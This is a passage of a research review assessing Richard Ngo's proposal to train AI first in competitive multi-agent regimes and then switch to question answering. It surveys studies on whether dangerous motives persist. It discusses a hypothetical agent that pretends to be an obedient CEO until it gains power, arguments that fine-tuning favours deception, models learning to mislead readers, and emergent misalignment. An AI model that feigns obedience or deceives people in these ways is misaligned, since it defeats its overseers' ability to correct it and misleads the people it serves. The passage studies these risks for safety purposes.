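The second half of the key hypothesis is still open. Developers add agentic training because they want models that can do agentic work, which doesn't show that progress through question answering has become difficult. Singhal and colleagues found that a model solved 63.5% of the problems on one software-engineering test when its middle stage of training included agent records, and 60.5% when it didn't. The comparison doesn't measure how fast a model already trained as an agent would improve at answering questions.

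### Do simulated worlds make better language models?

A direct version of Ngo's first proposed experiment would train an agent by RL in a simulated world, then train the same network on language, and compare it with a network whose training compute all went to language.

Han and colleagues propose something very close to this. They would train a model from scratch with RL on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, gradually make the tasks more complex, and then move the model to natural language. They would keep the middle layers and adapt the input and output layers, much as Ngo expected developers to retrain the system for new observations and actions. Their aim is better reasoning, not safety. They leave open which tasks to use and how to transfer the skills, and their Go experiment never reaches language. They also warn that this kind of training could become too expensive, because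 an agent has to gather its data through interaction, while text already exists. This warning is a reason to doubt Ngo's ranking, which treats the competitive regime as the easiest place to build intelligence.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment with the most competition. The researchers had language models play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against continually improving copies of themselves, then tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base's from 39.5% to 49.6%. When the smaller model was instead trained to imitate 25,000 expert game records, it reached only 39.7%. Playing against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, which suggests that the autocurriculum matters.

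The gains were much smaller for models that had already had more post-training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 percentage points, and a version of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4. Some of the other models' improvement may therefore have come from drawing out abilities they already had. *Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up using the same three games, tries to reward more abstract reasoning because skills learned in a game can remain tied to it.

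*SPIRAL* only resembles Ngo's test. Its models learned language before they played, and the researchers measured their reasoning right afterwards, with no further language training. The paper shows that competition can improve answers to questions, but not that it makes later training on questions faster.

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, come closer to the order Ngo suggested, with a simulated environment before human language. They had two small neural networks invent a code while playing a signalling game, in which a sender describes an object and a receiver picks it out from several candidates. They then pre-trained a language model of about 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 15 million tokens of this code, before training it on small amounts of various human languages. The best invented codes prepared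 the model better than Hindi did, but Hindi was an outlier, and Mandarin, French and Arabic did considerably better. However, the language model only read the messages from the game and never played it, so it had no experience of its own to carry over.

Larger gains have come from data with no agents in it. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, though pairs may cross. The model then needed 33% fewer tokens in total to predict English text as well as a model that hadn't trained on brackets. In tests on a smaller model, random strings made the results worse, and an equal amount of extra English helped less than the brackets did. Too much bracket training also hurt performance.

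In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found similar benefits from simple algorithmic exercises, such as removing repeated items from a list. After a small amount of training on these exercises, models reached their usual performance with 55% of the original data for ordinary text, 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics. In smaller tests, the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sequences, so it came from the structure of the exercises.

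In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of cells that change according to hidden rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The model had to work out each rule from the changing pattern. After starting with 164 million tokens of these patterns, a three-billion-parameter model learned from web text up to 1.6 times as fast and ended with about 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In a separate comparison, the patterns worked better than 1.6 billion tokens of additional text. Scores on reasoning tests improved less. On one set of school maths problems, for example, the share a model solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

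These results support the idea that an unusual first stage can make language easier to learn. They don't test Ngo's version of it, because brackets and cellular automata involve no actions, rewards or opponents. They don't support his point about grounding either, since the patterns don't depict the objects that words refer to. If anything, they weaken the case for starting in a dangerous regime, because a developer can get some of the same head start from data that involves no competition.

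## Do dangerous motives survive the change of regime?

Ngo's proposal depends on his second hypothesis, that a system loses the dangerous traits of its earlier regimes. If this is false, the proposal fails even if the switch costs little. Question answering may put little pressure on a system to become competitive, but this doesn't help if the system is already competitive. The developers would have paid extra for a highly intelligent agent that still has the motives of regime 4. They might even trust it more than an agent that had just finished competing, because it would have a record of harmless answers.

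The second hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the key hypothesis. Question answering gets easier after the switch only if the system keeps most of what it has learned, such as its concepts and its general ability to solve problems. So the curriculum works only if these last while the motives that developed alongside them fade. Ngo was very uncertain that this would happen.

### The agent that becomes a CEO

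Ngo himself makes the best argument against the hypothesis, in "Multi-agent safety". He imagines an agent that trains for a long time among other agents. Gathering resources helps it in almost every situation, so it comes to want resources for their own sake. Developers then fine-tune it to run a company, where they don't want it to hoard anything for itself.

The agent might lose its old goal of getting resources, or it might work out that the best way to get them in the long run is to act like an obedient CEO until it has more power. It would look like a good CEO either way. Ngo thought the pretence was more likely, because it takes only one more inference, while dropping the goal means undoing something that training repeatedly reinforced. He compared such goals to people's basic biological drives, which a little extra learning doesn't remove. He expected the argument to apply most to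 motives that are useful nearly everywhere, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, and regime 4 is likely to produce these motives.

In that post, Ngo proposed starting earlier, by rewarding agents for obeying human instructions during the long pre-training phase. A commenter doubted that this would avoid the problem, because agents that already valued self-preservation and resources when the instructions began could learn to obey as a means to those ends. The commenter saw this as inner misalignment, in which a trained system acquires goals other than the one its training rewarded.

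Ngo hoped that timing would make a big difference. He replied that fine-tuning agents for a CEO's work is like starting a new task 99% of the way through training, while training on instructions could start at 20%. Even 99% was probably too low, since the last 10,000 years of civilisation are much less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. Developers could also choose instructions that go against whatever the agents already want, which is much harder with a CEO's work. He agreed that the concern remained.

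This exchange affects when the curriculum should switch regimes. Ngo's post on curricula sets only a minimum, keeping the agent in regime 4 until it reaches a given level of competence. But the longer the agent competes, the more training reinforces its motives, and the less training is left to change them. To pretend, the agent also has to realise what its developers reward and that obeying now will benefit it later. So there should also be a maximum, with the developers leaving regime 4 before the agent can reason like this, but not so early that training in the safer regimes is still very slow.

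In the invented example with ten levels of competence, competition takes 3 of the 11.4 units of effort, so the switch comes about 26% of the way through training. This is much closer to Ngo's 20% than to his 99%. But there may be no suitable moment to switch, because an agent might already be able to pretend by the time it reasons well enough to learn quickly from questions.

Question answering also lacks the other advantage Ngo claimed for instructions. It gives the system no resources to gather, so it rarely trains against a desire for them. A motive that never affects the system's answers never reduces its reward. Developers could better address such motives in regimes 2 and 3, by adding tasks in which hoarding or deceiving others lowers an agent's reward. Ngo's curriculum doesn't include such tasks, but they would be close to what he recommended for instructions.

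Ngo repeated in *AGI safety from first principles* that late training may not remove the motives a system already has. Mark Xu (2021), in *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception*, went further and argued that training on one task and then fine-tuning on another makes deception more likely than training on the final task from the start. Suppose pre-training produces a model whose goal is to predict text, and fine-tuning then rewards it for human approval. The model already understands approval from the text it has read, so it can score well while keeping its old goal. Replacing that goal with approval is about as hard as teaching a new model to pursue approval. A model that was already deceptive during pre-training would probably stay deceptive, because it would have anticipated the fine-tuning.

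Xu assumed that pre-training gives a model a goal. A commenter thought this was probably false of language models, which they described as bundles of heuristics that match human text rather than systems trying to predict well. The commenter thought the argument might still apply to a model trained by RL on one task and then on another, though even that was unclear. This is a problem for Ngo because his curriculum starts with RL, so Xu's argument might apply to it even if it doesn't apply to models that start with text.

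### Learning bad habits and losing them

The relevant experiments use language models that had learned from text first, so each of them tests only part of Ngo's story.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models learn bad habits from competition. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning version. In some runs they also trained it to predict what the readers thought of both versions.

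Harmful content increased in nine out of ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. But the increases are less dramatic in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Misleading sales pitches by Llama rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60%, and disinformation in its social media posts fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%.

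So competition can teach a model to mislead people, as Ngo feared, though the effect here was small. The models learned by copying winning texts rather than by interacting with rivals. El and Zou looked for harm only in the kinds of text the models had been trained to write, and they didn't try to remove the habit with further training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did try this with a different bad behavior in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Further fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, all of which came from a single ambiguous case. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

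The health advice is the most encouraging result for Ngo, because harmless practice in one subject suppressed bad behaviour that came from another. His curriculum relies on this kind of transfer, since answering questions is nothing like competing with other agents. But after this retraining, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but did less to remove the original habit. The researchers also warned that their results cover only this type of misalignment.

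The order of training is an even bigger difference. GPT-4o's bad training was short and came after a huge amount of ordinary training, so the model had a harmless state to go back to. In Ngo's curriculum, the bad training is long and comes first.

GPT-4o's internal activity gives another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues studied it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. One, the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. They think the model may have learned such characters in pre-training, and that the insecure code then made them more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by locating the relevant part of a model's activity before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution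 of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

GPT-4o therefore still had the toxic persona after its safety training, and a narrow set of bad examples was enough to bring it out. Although being able to imitate a villain isn't the same as having a motive, good behaviour after later training is weak evidence that what a model learned earlier is gone.

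Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied how easily models return to earlier behavior. They fine-tuned three Llama models in three stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training error was lower for going back than for going forward in all 27 comparisons, although some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example).

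In another experiment, the researchers trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster. The drop then slowed, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were close to their pre-trained behaviour again. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

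Ji and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Under certain assumptions about the data, a small amount of further training weakens a model's fit to a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the model loses its fit to the safety data roughly 1,000 times as fast. The theorem doesn't cover motives, but if they behave similarly, a short period of competition followed by a long period of question answering would be much safer than the reverse. This is another reason to switch early. There is also a risk after the curriculum ends, because a customer who fine-tunes the finished question-answerer for another job might bring old habits back.

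### Cutting the motives out

If the motives don't fade, Ngo proposes removing the part of the network most responsible for them before the next regime begins. The system would then have to develop new motives, and Ngo hopes the later regimes would reward only limited ones. He thinks this could work with much cruder tools than those needed to read an AI's thoughts. As an example, he believes scientists already understand the human brain well enough to identify the parts most responsible for motivation, though he says he doesn't know much neuroscience.

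Steven Byrnes's picture of the brain in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* partly supports him. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. On his account, the cortex learns largely from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply evolved drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He thinks all other human desires, including those for compassion and justice, ultimately come from these drives. Motivation does seem to be localized, since researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting.

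However, Byrnes compares the steering system to an AI's reward function, which programmers write, not to part of the trained network. Ngo's curriculum already replaces the reward function whenever it changes regime. He wants to delete what the network learned from the old rewards, which in Byrnes's picture belongs with the cortex, where nothing is labeled. Byrnes doubts that people could make sense of millions of learned entries, some as hard to describe as the instincts of a charismatic salesperson. He also warns that a firm that keeps pausing its AI to inspect it may lose to one that doesn't, which is a serious problem for a method meant to be competitive.

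Byrnes's view of the brain also weakens Ngo's argument that early motives last, which compares them to human biological drives. If Byrnes is right, those drives last because the hypothalamus and brainstem keep rewarding people all their lives, not because evolution trained the cortex. An AI that changes regime stops receiving its old rewards, so its motives might be easier to change than a person's hunger. Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would reject his view of the cortex, so this is only a possibility.

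Ngo developed the remedy further in "Emergent modularity and safety". He used Daniel Filan and colleagues' definition of modularity, under which a network is modular if it divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. If one of these groups produced goal-directed agency or deception, developers could set its weights to zero and retrain the network to recover any useful abilities it had lost. Ngo called this "module pruning". He also suggested training agents to misbehave in limited ways, so that they would form a module for misbehaviour that developers could remove.

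He said the evidence that such modules match particular functions was mixed. Filan's group had found simple networks to be surprisingly modular, and other researchers had found small circuits with understandable functions, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. A commenter added that brains, unlike standard artificial networks, are pushed toward modularity because communication between distant neurons takes more resources than communication between close ones.

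Even an agent that completely lost its dangerous motives on leaving regime 4 could develop them again in regime 3, because the large simulations there reward large-scale goals. Removing the motives would make more sense just before regime 2 or regime 1.

### Separating goals from knowledge

Pruning is useful only if the system's knowledge survives it, which Ngo's second proposed experiment would test. Two results from 2025 are relevant to this question.

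Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned a model of its environment. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, either of which will do. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices reveal the probability *P* that a given action leads to a given state. The error in the estimate is at most

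√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

where *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row and *δ* is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For example, suppose *P* is 50% and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one. If it can handle 11 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 24 percentage points of the truth. With 101 sub-goals, it is within about 7.5. By contrast, an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model at all.

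This supports Ngo's belief that training on long-term tasks builds knowledge worth keeping. The original proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't. But the theorem doesn't show where the knowledge is in the network, or that removing the goals would leave it intact. The agents it describes receive their goals from outside, so anyone can change the goal without changing the knowledge, whereas Ngo is worried about goals that have become part of the network.

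The proof does suggest an alternative to pruning, which is to extract the world model and discard the agent. This works only if the agent pursues whatever goals its questioners give it, and an agent with strong motives of its own might not.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in model of the game and learned by RL over 250 million moves. Simple classifiers given its internal activity could predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, far better than classifiers given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to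 targets, and the agent abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed.

Ngo was therefore right that fairly crude tools can find this kind of thinking, at least in a small network. Removing it looks harder. The plans were about equally easy to read in all three of the network's layers, so there was no single planning layer to cut out. The activity that represents the agent's plan to push a box also represents where the box will go, so deleting the plan would delete some of the agent's knowledge of the future. The study looked for plans rather than motives. The agent's only task was to solve the puzzle, and Bush and colleagues didn't try to find where in the network that goal might be.

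The work on personas suggests that steering features would be more precise than deleting neurons. A feature is a direction in the network's activity, usually spread over many neurons, and researchers can steer a model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. Wang and colleagues found the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues strengthened single features in aligned models and produced misaligned behaviour at rates of up to 62%. They also brought misaligned models back to nearly normal by steering them the other way.

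A developer might be able to suppress a dangerous trait like this between regimes without cutting out a whole module. But Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing a model before and after a short period of bad training, and they already knew what bad behaviour to look for. A system that began its training in competition would have no harmless earlier version for comparison.
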